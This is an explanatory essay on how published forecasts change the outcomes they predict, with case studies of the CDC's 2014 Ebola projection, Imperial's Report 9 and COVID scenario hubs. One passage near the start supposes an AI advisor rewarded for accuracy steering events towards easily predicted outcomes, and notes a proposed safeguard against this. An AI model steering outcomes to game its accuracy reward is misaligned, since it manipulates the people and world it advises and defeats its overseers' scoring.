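### The stable forecast and the most accurate one

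Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of success. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes after somebody publishes forecast θ, and let ℓ be the loss. A performatively stable forecast θₛ has the lowest expected loss on the outcomes that follow its own publication:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₛ)

A performatively optimal forecast θₒ has the lowest expected loss when every alternative faces the outcomes that it would itself have caused:

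θₒ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

A forecaster can check stability with the data at hand, but finding the optimal forecast requires knowing how people would have reacted to forecasts that nobody published.

In the original epidemic, a forecast of 6,250 cases is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. If the strength of the reaction is instead uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the stable forecast is still 6,250, because that is the average number of cases that follows it. But a forecast of about 6,154 has a slightly lower expected squared error. A lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, so uncertainty about the reaction adds less error. The average number of cases then rises to about 6,308, so the most accurate forecast is too low on average and leads to slightly more illness than the stable one.

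*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts that guide policy. A forecaster who accounts for the policymaker's reaction to be more accurate will generally publish a biased forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning and steering. A forecaster can become more accurate by understanding the world better (learning) or by pushing it towards outcomes that are easier to predict (steering). An AI advisor rewarded for accuracy would have an incentive to steer, which is why some researchers propose scoring such advisors only on answers that nobody read.

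A stable forecast, meaning one that is still right on average after it is published, can be among the least accurate available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average, but the event is then about as unpredictable as a coin toss. Forecasting 0% would make the probability 1%, which is slightly wrong but far more informative. The average squared error would fall from about 0.25 to 0.01.

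### Randomised forecasts

Perdomo proved that a forecaster who may randomise between forecasts can always be right on average, however abruptly people react. Randomising may be necessary because a single stable model can be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that once feedback is even slightly too strong for retraining to converge, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. They consider an efficient general method unlikely. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters, whereas a fixed point for one number, like the 4,545 in the epidemic example, is easy to calculate.

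*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that many ordinary learning methods avoid this difficulty if the developers keep every version of a model and pick one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable even if no single version is. However, it could require a great many versions, and a large social media platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method that needs far fewer versions.

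These results are much more useful to a company that makes thousands of predictions a day, and can let its errors average out, than to a health ministry that publishes one forecast per epidemic. In the school example, the ministry could choose its forecast at random, publishing 4,999 cases with a probability of 37.5% and 5,000 otherwise. Its forecasts and the resulting cases would then both average about 5,000, but each epidemic would have either 10,000 cases or 2,000, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 3,000.

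## Epidemic projections and warnings that people acted on

Health agencies usually publish projections of what will happen if nobody does anything more, hoping to prompt action, rather than forecasts that allow for people's reactions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did this in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through West Africa. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected that, without additional interventions or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases.

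The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*). Some people concluded that the warning had worked and others that the model had been wrong, and both views had some merit.

### Where the 1.4 million came from

The CDC's model was a spreadsheet that sorted patients into three groups: those in treatment units, those at home or elsewhere in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups infected fewer than one other person each on average, so the epidemic could grow only through the third. The modellers adjusted the spreadsheet until it matched the cases reported up to late August, then used it to project later cases.

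The huge total comes mostly from repeated doubling. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, and Liberia's were doubling faster. At the 20-day rate, the 8,000 cases projected for the end of September would become about 390,000 by 20 January. If cases had doubled every 30 days instead, they would have reached only about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that limiting such projections to about three months might be more appropriate, but theirs ran nearly five months beyond the last data.

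The larger figure came from a correction for unreported cases. The modellers calculated how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have been using on 28 August. Experts estimated that the real number was about 2.5 times as high, so the modellers multiplied the reported cases by 2.5. The smaller and larger figures assume the same exponential growth, so the range of uncertainty the paper presents between them reflects only doubt about unreported cases.

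Mixing up the two figures makes the projection look even worse than it was. *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, puts the estimate at 65 times what happened. This seems to come from dividing 1.4 million, which includes unreported cases, by the roughly 21,000 cases reported by mid-January. Comparing only reported cases gives a factor of 26, which is still an enormous error if the projection is read as a plain prediction.

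The same paper also projected what would happen if governments acted. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safer community settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Another set of projections, in which the share of patients in treatment units rises from 10% to 70% over 90 days, showed how delay would worsen the epidemic.

| Start of the expansion | Highest number of new reported cases per day |
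|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 |
| 23 October | 4,178 |
| 22 November | 10,184, on the last day modelled |

Scenario designers seldom say how likely their conditions are, but Meltzer and colleagues gave a rough probability for theirs. They wrote in the paper's summary that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the United States and international organisations delivered the extra help they had just promised. The CDC was therefore publishing a number it didn't expect to come true. In the accompanying *Questions and Answers*, it called the estimates "a warning and a call to action".

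### The headlines

The *Washington Post* kept the condition in its headline, which said that Ebola could infect 1.4 million people "if trends continue". The *New York Times* and CNN left it out of their headlines but included it in their articles, as the excerpts in KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015* show. The Reuters headline, "U.S. forecasts more than 500,000 Ebola cases in West Africa", had neither a "could" nor an "if". A second KFF digest, *Media Sources Continue To Report On CDC, WHO Estimates Of Ebola's Spread*, includes the Reuters headline and a rare one about the hopeful projection, CQ HealthBeat's "CDC Says Swift Global Response May Stem Ebola Outbreak".

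Many reports called the 1.4 million figure a worst-case scenario. This is better than presenting it as the expected total, but it suggests the extreme end of a range, when the CDC had extended the trend at the time. A reader who hears "worst case" may conclude that the number is unlikely without learning that it depends on what governments do.

Even Peter Piot, one of the scientists who discovered Ebola, seems to have taken the projection for a prediction. Piot, then director of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that "we should certainly not assume that our collective efforts won't have any impact", but the CDC had projected the epidemic both with and without further efforts. In the same press release, the School's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), his colleague Adam Kucharski made the stronger objection that a single number could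 not capture so much uncertainty, even with caveats.

By 19 November, the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, had told a Senate hearing that the agency no longer expected the summer's projections to come true (Stobbe, 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*). This would have sounded like a retraction to anyone who had read only the headlines.

### How far the warning defeated itself

The warning was self-defeating only if it led to help or caution that would not otherwise have come, and if that response prevented hundreds of thousands of cases.

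People close to the response believe the warning brought help. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization told the Associated Press that it "galvanized countries — and people". Chowell and colleagues think dire early estimates were probably the catalyst for the strong international response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and other CDC staff, reports that the agency's leaders recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projections. Ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015, nearly half of it from the United States. But Fukuda was a former colleague of Meltzer's, the CDC was reviewing its own work, and none of these people measured what donors would have given without the projections.

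The headlines about the projection came too late to cause the largest American commitment. President Obama announced on 16 September that he was sending 3,000 troops, a week before the CDC released its paper. The agency's modellers had been advising officials since early September, so unpublished estimates may have influenced the decision. If so, the projection had its greatest effect on a few officials who could ask about its assumptions.

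Much of that commitment also came too late to stop the epidemic in Liberia. Weekly cases had fallen from a peak of more than 300 to fewer than 100 by the time the first American-built treatment centre opened in November, according to a report on the website Central Maine. The US military's 11 centres treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*. Other aid arrived sooner, including treatment beds run by other organisations. But many officials thought that cheap measures taken by Liberians had helped much more than the American centres, the *New York Times* reported in an article excerpted in KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*.

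The CDC estimated how many Ebola cases isolation had prevented in Liberia. Its model had projected 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October, and the country reported 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) fitted the model to the newer data, then reran it assuming that every patient was at home without isolation from 23 September onwards. The rerun produced 9,097 more cases, and they credited treatment units and safer community settings with preventing them.

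This is only a little over half of the gap between the projection and the count. Without any isolation, the refitted model gives about 15,300 cases, well short of the original projection of 23,000. The original projection assumed that about 18% of patients were in treatment units or safer settings, so the refitted model produced fewer cases under worse conditions. Changes before 23 September could explain some of the difference, but the first projection was probably also too high.

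Even the 9,097 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Washington and Meltzer chose the percentages of patients in each setting to make the model match the falling number of cases, rather than counting the patients. This method assumes that isolation caused the fall. The calculation also doesn't show how much of the isolation was due to foreign aid, let alone to a published forecast.

People in Liberia saw their neighbours dying, which was a more obvious reason to be careful than a paper from Atlanta. Someone who stopped touching the sick for that reason made the condition "no changes in community behaviour" false, even if they had never heard of the projection. A conditional forecast can therefore fail as a plain prediction because people react to the epidemic, not only to the forecast. Crediting the warning with the whole gap between projected and actual cases would also credit it with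 precautions people took because of the epidemic itself.

Researchers have measured public attention to these forecasts better than their effect on behaviour. Chowell and colleagues found that Google searches for "Exponential Ebola" rose and fell roughly with the number of cases. The searches show that the idea of exponential growth reached the public, but not that it changed anyone's behaviour. They may have followed the news about cases rather than the projections.

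The warning probably helped bring in aid, and the aid probably prevented some cases, but there is little reason to think it prevented anything close to half a million. The projection would probably still have been far too high if the CDC had kept it secret.

### Faults in the models

In the University of Michigan's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015), Aaron King, an ecologist at the university, argued that the Ebola forecasts were wrong partly because the intervention succeeded and partly because modellers had used inappropriate methods.

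Some modellers fitted their models to the running total of cases instead of to each week's new cases. If clinics miss ten cases one week, only that week's count is too low, but the running total stays ten too low in every later week. A modeller who treats each total as independent evidence will count the same error many times and become too confident. Running totals also look smooth, which makes the model seem to fit well.

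In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) estimated how many people an early patient infects on average, using simulated epidemics for which they knew the true value. They generated 500 data sets at each of three levels of measurement error. When they used running totals of cases, ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time.

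But the estimates were about right on average, whichever data they were based on. The fault that King and colleagues demonstrated most clearly therefore makes forecasters overconfident but doesn't make their forecasts systematically too high. It supports Kucharski's complaint about the single number, but does less to explain why the CDC's number was 26 times the count.

The assumption of exponential growth explains more. Chowell and colleagues found that outbreaks in individual districts had usually slowed after a few rounds of infection, even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola spreads mainly within families and among people who care for the sick, so it soon runs out of new people to infect nearby. National totals hid these slowdowns because the disease kept reaching new districts. The detailed data became public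 only in November 2014, so the CDC's modellers could not have used them.

Part of this slowdown happened because frightened people changed their behaviour, which meant the CDC's condition no longer held. The rest came from patterns of contact between people, which would have slowed the epidemic even if the condition had held. The CDC's projection was therefore probably too high even as a conditional forecast, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

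Other forecasters besides the CDC overestimated the epidemic. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 publications and found 22 models that forecast case numbers assuming no additional response. Eighteen of them forecast too many. There was an additional response, so even perfect models of this kind would have forecast too many cases. The models also drew largely on the same public data, so the 18 overestimates are weaker evidence against them than 18 independent errors would be.

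Chretien and colleagues also found that forecast errors grew by 29% for each additional week into the future, and were 90% smaller in models that restrained growth over time. A modeller could, for instance, make transmission decline gradually without specifying a cause. This reduces errors partly because it allows for precautions that people will take later. It makes the projection more accurate as a plain prediction but less useful as a conditional one, because a curve that already includes some precautions no longer shows what would happen without them.

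A model that assumes growth will slow can also produce a forecast that is too low. *Is West Africa approaching a catastrophic phase* used curves that level off, and correctly indicated in October 2014 that exponential growth in Liberia was over. It projected that Ebola would eventually infect 0.10 to 0.12% of the population, or about 4,300 to 5,200 people. Liberia had reported 6,525 cases by the end of October.

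*Nature* reported the falling numbers under the headline *Models overestimate Ebola cases*. Rivers (2014) replied in *Ebola* that this misrepresented the models' purpose, and that counts below the projected baseline were early signs that the response was working. She was right that the baseline wasn't meant as a prediction. But low counts are a sign of success only if the baseline is accurate, because a baseline that is too high makes any response look effective.

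### Forecasts meant to alarm

Meltzer told the Associated Press that he was "not sorry" about the projection, and he dismissed more complicated models as out of touch with what politicians need. He liked a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number. In Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, Meltzer explained that the modellers were telling policymakers what would happen if nobody acted.

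This is a conditional forecast, and it is not dishonest to publish one to make people act. The problem arises when the forecaster benefits from leaving out the condition. The Reserve Bank of Australia left out caveats because it feared they would weaken its message of support, and a health agency seeking money to fight an epidemic has a similar motive. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health at Boston University, told the Associated Press that calling an estimate motivational is another way of saying that it isn't scientific. That goes too far, since a true warning can also motivate people, but an intent to motivate is a good reason to check a warning carefully.

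King thinks public health officials lose people's confidence if they cry wolf. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* also suggests that it will be harder to get the world's attention next time. Neither gives evidence that trust fell. A forecaster who states the condition clearly should lose less trust when the outcome is better than projected, but the Ebola coverage shows how little control the forecaster has over whether headlines include it.

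A more visible problem is that plans based on the projection were hard to stop. The United States cancelled only two of its 17 planned treatment centres, although cases had fallen sharply. Francis Kateh, who helped lead the Liberian response, knew that many of the centres might never receive a patient, but told the *New York Times* that "the train was coming full force". American officials replied that nobody could have known where the next outbreak would be, and one did appear in December near a centre that had just opened. That is a fair reason to have some spare beds, but a plan designed for 70% of a rapidly growing number of patients should change when the number stops growing.

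### Report 9 and the forecast that nobody withdrew

The British argument about Covid-19 began with a similar number. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a paper known as Report 9. The team predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in an unmitigated epidemic", but described the absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour as unlikely. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020) quoted the prediction for doctors with its condition intact.

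Report 9 also modelled two kinds of response. Mitigation, which included isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting older people, would roughly halve the deaths. Suppression would require distancing by the whole population, on and off for up to two years. In the strictest version, which also closed schools and universities, projected deaths ranged from several thousand to several tens of thousands, depending on how infectious the virus was and how early the measures began.

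Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. American commentators said he had walked back his forecast of half a million. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus response coordinator, told reporters that the British had adjusted their number from half a million to 20,000.

Ferguson explained on Twitter that he had not revised his forecast. His team still expected about 500,000 deaths without controls, and now thought the virus was slightly more transmissible than they had before. The figure of 20,000 deaths assumed the strict measures that the government had since introduced. Birx compared the expected deaths with no measures to the expected deaths under suppression, and mistook the difference for a revision. Five years later, Reuters made the same mistake with the International Energy Agency's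 oil scenarios.

Critics would have had a stronger case against Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths than against his figure of half a million. The condition for the 20,000 more or less held, because the lockdown continued, yet British hospitals alone had reported more than 20,000 deaths by the end of April. The half a million was a projection for a country that did nothing, and Britain did take measures.

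People kept attacking the larger number. In November 2020, The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) examined a widely shared image that listed Ferguson's supposed failures, several of which had also appeared in the *Spectator* and *National Review*. The fact-checkers rated it false because the 500,000 deaths were a projection of what would happen without government action. They also called the figures in the image upper limits and worst cases, which isn't quite right for Report 9, because its model gave roughly half a million deaths under ordinary assumptions about the virus if nobody did anything to stop it.

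The image also claimed that Ferguson had predicted 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. The government had announced the 65,000, based on his modelling, as a reasonable worst case to plan for. An official review later called its publication "unhelpful", and Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that such figures had not made the likely risk clear. So the British government had known about this misreading for nearly a decade before Covid-19.

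### Models that change the epidemic they describe

The philosophers Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White, Donal Khosrowi and Mathias Frisch use Report 9 as one of their main examples in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021). They argue that the Imperial model may have influenced the epidemic through scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Economists had long discussed how their models can change markets, and the paper extends this idea to epidemiology. It concludes that this influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but that a model can also succeed in another sense, by changing the epidemic's course.

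A wildly exaggerated model could frighten people into staying at home, so prompting people to act is not enough to make a model successful. It seems better to ask whether the model gave them a good reason to act, which requires its conditional forecast to be roughly correct. If half a million people would have died without controls, Report 9 was useful whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

The report's influence is also hard to measure. On the day it came out, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel, and television news was showing overwhelmed hospitals in Italy. People moved around much less that week, but they had several reasons to. To isolate the report's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who had and had not seen the projection, but few people miss a forecast that is in every newspaper.

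### Which Omicron scenarios to model

A different dispute broke out in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread through Britain. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April if the government added no restrictions beyond those it had just announced. They assumed that Omicron was as severe as the earlier Delta variant.

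Fraser Nelson, the editor of the *Spectator*, asked on Twitter why there was no scenario with a milder variant. Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling committee, replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally only interested in situations that required a decision. Nelson took this as evidence that officials had asked for bad news and left out an equally plausible alternative.

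Medley's answer makes some sense if the modellers are preparing for an emergency, because a mild wave may not need any preparation. But a minister deciding whether to impose restrictions does need the mild scenario, because it is the best argument for not imposing them. Suppose restrictions would cut deaths by 40%, from 50,000 to 30,000 if the variant is severe and from 10,000 to 6,000 if it is mild. They would save 20,000 lives in the severe case and 4,000 in the mild one, or 12,000 on average if the two cases are equally likely. A minister who sees only the severe case will think they save 20,000.

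Nelson's suspicion was less well founded. Nobody knew in mid-December how severe Omicron would be in Britain, so there was little basis for calling the two cases equally plausible. The modellers had stated their assumption about severity, and they could leave out a scenario without predicting that it wouldn't happen. But a newspaper reader who sees a range from 25,000 to 75,000 deaths will naturally think it covers everything the scientists consider possible.

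The government added no further restrictions in England before Christmas, so new restrictions do not explain why the outcome in the warning did not happen. Omicron turned out to be milder than Delta, and many people became more careful or got booster vaccinations without any new law.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, criticised a different misuse of scenarios. It found that before the pandemic, government planners had relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst-case scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with its effects instead of preventing the disease from spreading. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, had told the Inquiry that the plans dealt with questions such as whether there were enough body bags. The scenario assumed that a disease would spread through the whole country, and planners prepared for the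 deaths as if the spread could not be prevented.

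## Judging a conditional forecast after the event

Suppose a modeller projects 10,000 cases in a town if nobody takes precautions, but people take them and 4,000 fall ill. It would be unfair to call the projection wrong by 6,000, because its condition wasn't met. But if the modeller can dismiss any criticism that way, a projection of 50,000 would have been just as hard to fault.

Forecasters can nearly always excuse a failed conditional forecast by saying that its condition wasn't met, because conditions hardly ever hold exactly. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts also embraced claims that a predicted outcome had nearly happened when those claims protected their conditional forecasts from refutation, since they could then say they had been almost right.

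Forecasters who make many similar conditional forecasts can score the ones whose conditions held and leave out the rest. This method doesn't work for an epidemic that happens once, under conditions that nobody projected.

### Splitting the miss in two

What the modeller can do is run the same model again with the conditions that actually occurred. The miss then has two parts:

outcome − projection = (outcome − re-run) + (re-run − projection)

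If the re-run, with the precautions people really took, gives 4,500 cases, this becomes

4,000 − 10,000 = (4,000 − 4,500) + (4,500 − 10,000)

The model accounts for 500 of the miss and the failed condition for 5,500, so the modeller did rather well.

The same calculation can show that a model was bad even though its projection was close. Suppose another town also had a projection of 10,000 and 9,800 people fell ill, but re-running the model with the town's precautions gives only 6,000. Although the projection missed by just 200, the model was 3,800 too low for the conditions that occurred. The failed condition had made the projection 4,000 too high, which nearly cancelled the model's error.

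The modellers must change only the condition in the re-run. If they also adjust how infectious the disease is until the curve fits, almost none of the error will be attributed to the model, however bad the original projection was. The CDC's re-analysis of Ebola in Liberia had a similar weakness. The condition must also be clear. A strict but fair rule is that anything the forecaster didn't state as a condition is part of the forecast.

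Even a careful re-run doesn't test the original projection directly, because the part of the miss that the split assigns to the failed condition is itself the model's estimate. Suppose that 7,000 people in the first town would have fallen ill without precautions. The projection of 10,000 was then 3,000 too high, and the precautions prevented 3,000 cases, not the 5,500 that the model estimated. But if the model overestimates both the number of cases without precautions and the effect of precautions, it can still give 4,500 for the town with precautions, and the split will attribute only 500 cases of the miss to model error.

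### Old climate models and actual emissions

Climate scientists have used a version of this split to judge projections going back to 1970. They seldom re-run models that old, so *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, instead compared how much warming each model projected for a given change in forcing, the effect of greenhouse gases and other factors on the Earth's energy balance. A model that assumed too much forcing could still pass this test if it responded to that forcing correctly.

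Hausfather and colleagues found that 10 of 17 projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and that 14 were once they allowed for the actual forcing. Some of that increase may reflect uncertainty in the estimates of past forcing, because a wider margin of error makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. The average skill score, which measures how close the projections came, was 0.69 with or without the adjustment.

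The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, B, gave about 54% more warming than occurred, but it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model would still have been about 21% too warm with the correct forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). The forcing assumption therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths of the excess warming. The model accounts for the rest, and that remaining error is within the margin of error.

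By contrast, one projection from 1970 matched later temperatures even though its warming for a given forcing was too high. It included only carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

A critic objected in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be* that Hansen had called the highest scenario, A, "Business As Usual". Forcing in that scenario grew almost twice as fast as it did in reality. The objection is fair criticism of the label, as it was for RCP8.5, but the model responded to forcing about as the real climate did, so the objection isn't evidence against the model.

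### Scoring the pandemic scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had a harder problem, because its scenarios made assumptions about vaccines, variants and behaviour at once. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the 14 rounds of projections the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two assumptions with two values each, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less infectious variant.

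Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the true value fell between the two values the scenarios assumed. If the scenarios assumed that 70% or 80% of people would get vaccinated, any actual rate between those counted as a success. The hub succeeded with 14 of the 19 assumptions they could check. They could not check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures, because they found no data that matched them closely enough. These are the assumptions most likely to prove wrong if the public reacts to the projections.

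To judge the models, they then looked for the weeks in which a scenario had been close to reality. They discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant passed 50% prevalence nationally, which removed a fifth of the projection weeks. On average, such a variant reached that level 22 weeks into a projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions came closest to the truth, or two scenarios if the data couldn't show which was closer. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

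The table shows how the hub's combined projection, which merged the individual teams' projections, did in these weeks. The error score penalises ranges that miss the outcome or are too wide, so a ratio below 1 means the hub did better than the alternative.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the hub's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
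| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Howerton and colleagues describe the hub's 95% ranges as near their target, which is generous, because outcomes fell outside them about one time in five instead of one in twenty. But the median individual model's ranges missed more than half the time, so combining the models helped a great deal.

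The comparison with four-week forecasts puts the hub at a disadvantage, because those forecasts could use much more recent data. But choosing the most realistic scenario afterwards favours the hub, since a hospital manager reading four scenarios in advance would not have known which to use. The hub was also poor at predicting increases, which are the changes hospitals most need to know about. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, its middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

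The Delta wave of 2021 shows that projection errors don't always come from the scenarios. In two rounds the hub's scenarios correctly bracketed how infectious Delta was, and in one of those rounds they also bracketed vaccine uptake, yet the projections missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people relaxed during a quiet early summer. The scenarios had not specified either factor, so the teams had to predict both and got them wrong. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, helped by early data from South Africa.

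If the models were sound, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should also have been the most accurate, but they were in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, like the modeller in the second town. Howerton and colleagues suggest re-running the models with the observed conditions, which could separate errors in the models from errors in the assumptions better than selecting the weeks when the assumptions were realistic.

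### The Imperial model and the 20,000 deaths

Four physicists at the University of Edinburgh used a public version of the Imperial College pandemic code to reproduce the main results of Report 9 (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*). They then simulated school closures, isolation, household quarantine and general distancing for three months from late March 2020, and compared the results with Britain's recorded deaths.

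They found that the model would have given a good forecast if each early patient had infected about 3.5 others, rather than the 2.2 and 2.4 used in Report 9's mitigation scenarios. Because the epidemic had begun earlier than Report 9 implied, they also changed the starting point so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April.

The two-part split requires a re-run that corrects only the conditions, but Rice and colleagues also corrected the modellers' estimates. Whether Britain locked down was a condition, while how infectious the virus was and how far it had already spread were facts the modellers had to estimate. The re-run therefore shows that the model could reproduce the first wave, not that the March projections were accurate. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changing other parameters might have fitted the data too. They also say that not having the right values in early March was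 not a failure of the model. That is true of the equations, but ministers had to rely on the projections, which also depended on those values.

The people involved were less cautious in public. In Imperial's news story, Scheuber and van Elsland presented the paper as confirming the group's key projections and quoted Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh physicists, as calling the model "remarkably accurate".

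The re-analysis was then misread in the same way. In the model, adding school and university closures to some other measures increased total deaths because the measures ended after a few months, no vaccine arrived, and a large second wave followed. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, omitted all of these conditions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse warned that the result "should not be interpreted as a prediction". Matt Keeling, another modeller, pointed out that the press release left out the crucial assumption, which the paper had included.

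Ferguson's estimate that a lockdown would probably keep deaths below about 20,000 is a simpler test of the Imperial team. Hospital deaths alone had passed that number by the end of April. In his March evidence, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020), he said that the estimate came from Report 9 and was not a detailed projection from the latest data, and that the toll could be substantially lower.

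When Ferguson returned to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June, the official toll was over 40,000, and he expected around 50,000 deaths in the first wave. The chair asked what had gone wrong, and Ferguson said that far more infected travellers had arrived from Italy and Spain than his team had realised. In March they had thought border checks missed about two-thirds of imported cases, but the true figure was probably 90%. He also said about half the deaths were related to care homes, which the team had assumed would be shielded, as government policy intended.

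Missing the travellers was an error in the forecast, because they had already arrived when Ferguson gave the estimate. The care homes are a better excuse, because the government failed to do what the modellers had assumed. But in March Ferguson had named only lockdown and intense social distancing as conditions, so listeners would not have known that the estimate also depended on shielding care homes. Even if perfect shielding had prevented half of the 50,000 deaths, 25,000 people would still have died.

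### Should a projection have to pass the same tests as a forecast?

William Briggs, a statistician then at the libertarian Cato Institute, thought scientists used the word "projection" to avoid being tested. In the conference abstract *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, Briggs (2014) argued that all three "face the same burden of verification", and that calling a bad forecast a mere projection does not rescue a flawed model.

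Briggs was right that the label "projection" shouldn't exempt a model from testing. The usual reply is that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on politics and technology, but Briggs had largely allowed for this. He accepted that if a forecast depends on a high oil price and the price stays low, no forecast has been made. The same model also implies a forecast for a low oil price, however, and he wanted scientists to calculate that one afterwards and check it. This amounts to re-running the model with the actual oil price, so a failed condition doesn't count as the model's mistake.

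A conditional forecast is harder to judge when its condition is far from anything that occurs, because even a good re-run then reveals little about it. A model that correctly predicts an epidemic with strict measures may still be wrong about one without any. At the June hearing, the MP Graham Stringer asked Woolhouse whether epidemic models could be falsified. Woolhouse said they could, and cited his group's 2001 prediction that a foot-and-mouth epidemic would double in eight days, which it did. He also recommended checking models against data not used to build them, such as blood tests showing how many people had been infected. Both tests can reveal a bad model early, but neither can confirm a projection of half a million deaths in a country that takes no measures.

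### What to record in advance

Most of the difficulties in these evaluations came from information that nobody had written down, or from choices that the evaluators had to make afterwards. For a fair test, forecasters should publish the following with the projection:

- **The condition and how to check it.** The hub's assumptions about distancing were precise, but no available data could show whether they had held.
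- **Other assumptions about what people will do.** If the estimate of 20,000 deaths depended on shielding care homes, Ferguson needed to say so in March.
- **The code and inputs.** Imperial never released the original code for Report 9, so the Edinburgh team used a re-created version. Hausfather and colleagues had to read some old forcing figures off published graphs.
- **The projected range for each scenario, and the method of scoring it.** This includes the alternative to beat, because the hub looks good next to an assumption of no change and poor next to four-week forecasts.
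- **A rule for when the condition has failed.** Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can discard the weeks that look worst.

The hub already did much of this by putting its scenarios and projections in a public repository. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that helps other groups collect and evaluate projections in the same way.

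### Do failed forecasts cost trust?

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, raised the same worry about climate change that King had raised about Ebola, that false alarms reduce the public's trust in scientists. They collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970. According to a press release from their university, Carnegie Mellon, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates for 48 of these had passed without an apocalypse by the end of 2020. About 43% of the 79 included no mention of uncertainty about the date.

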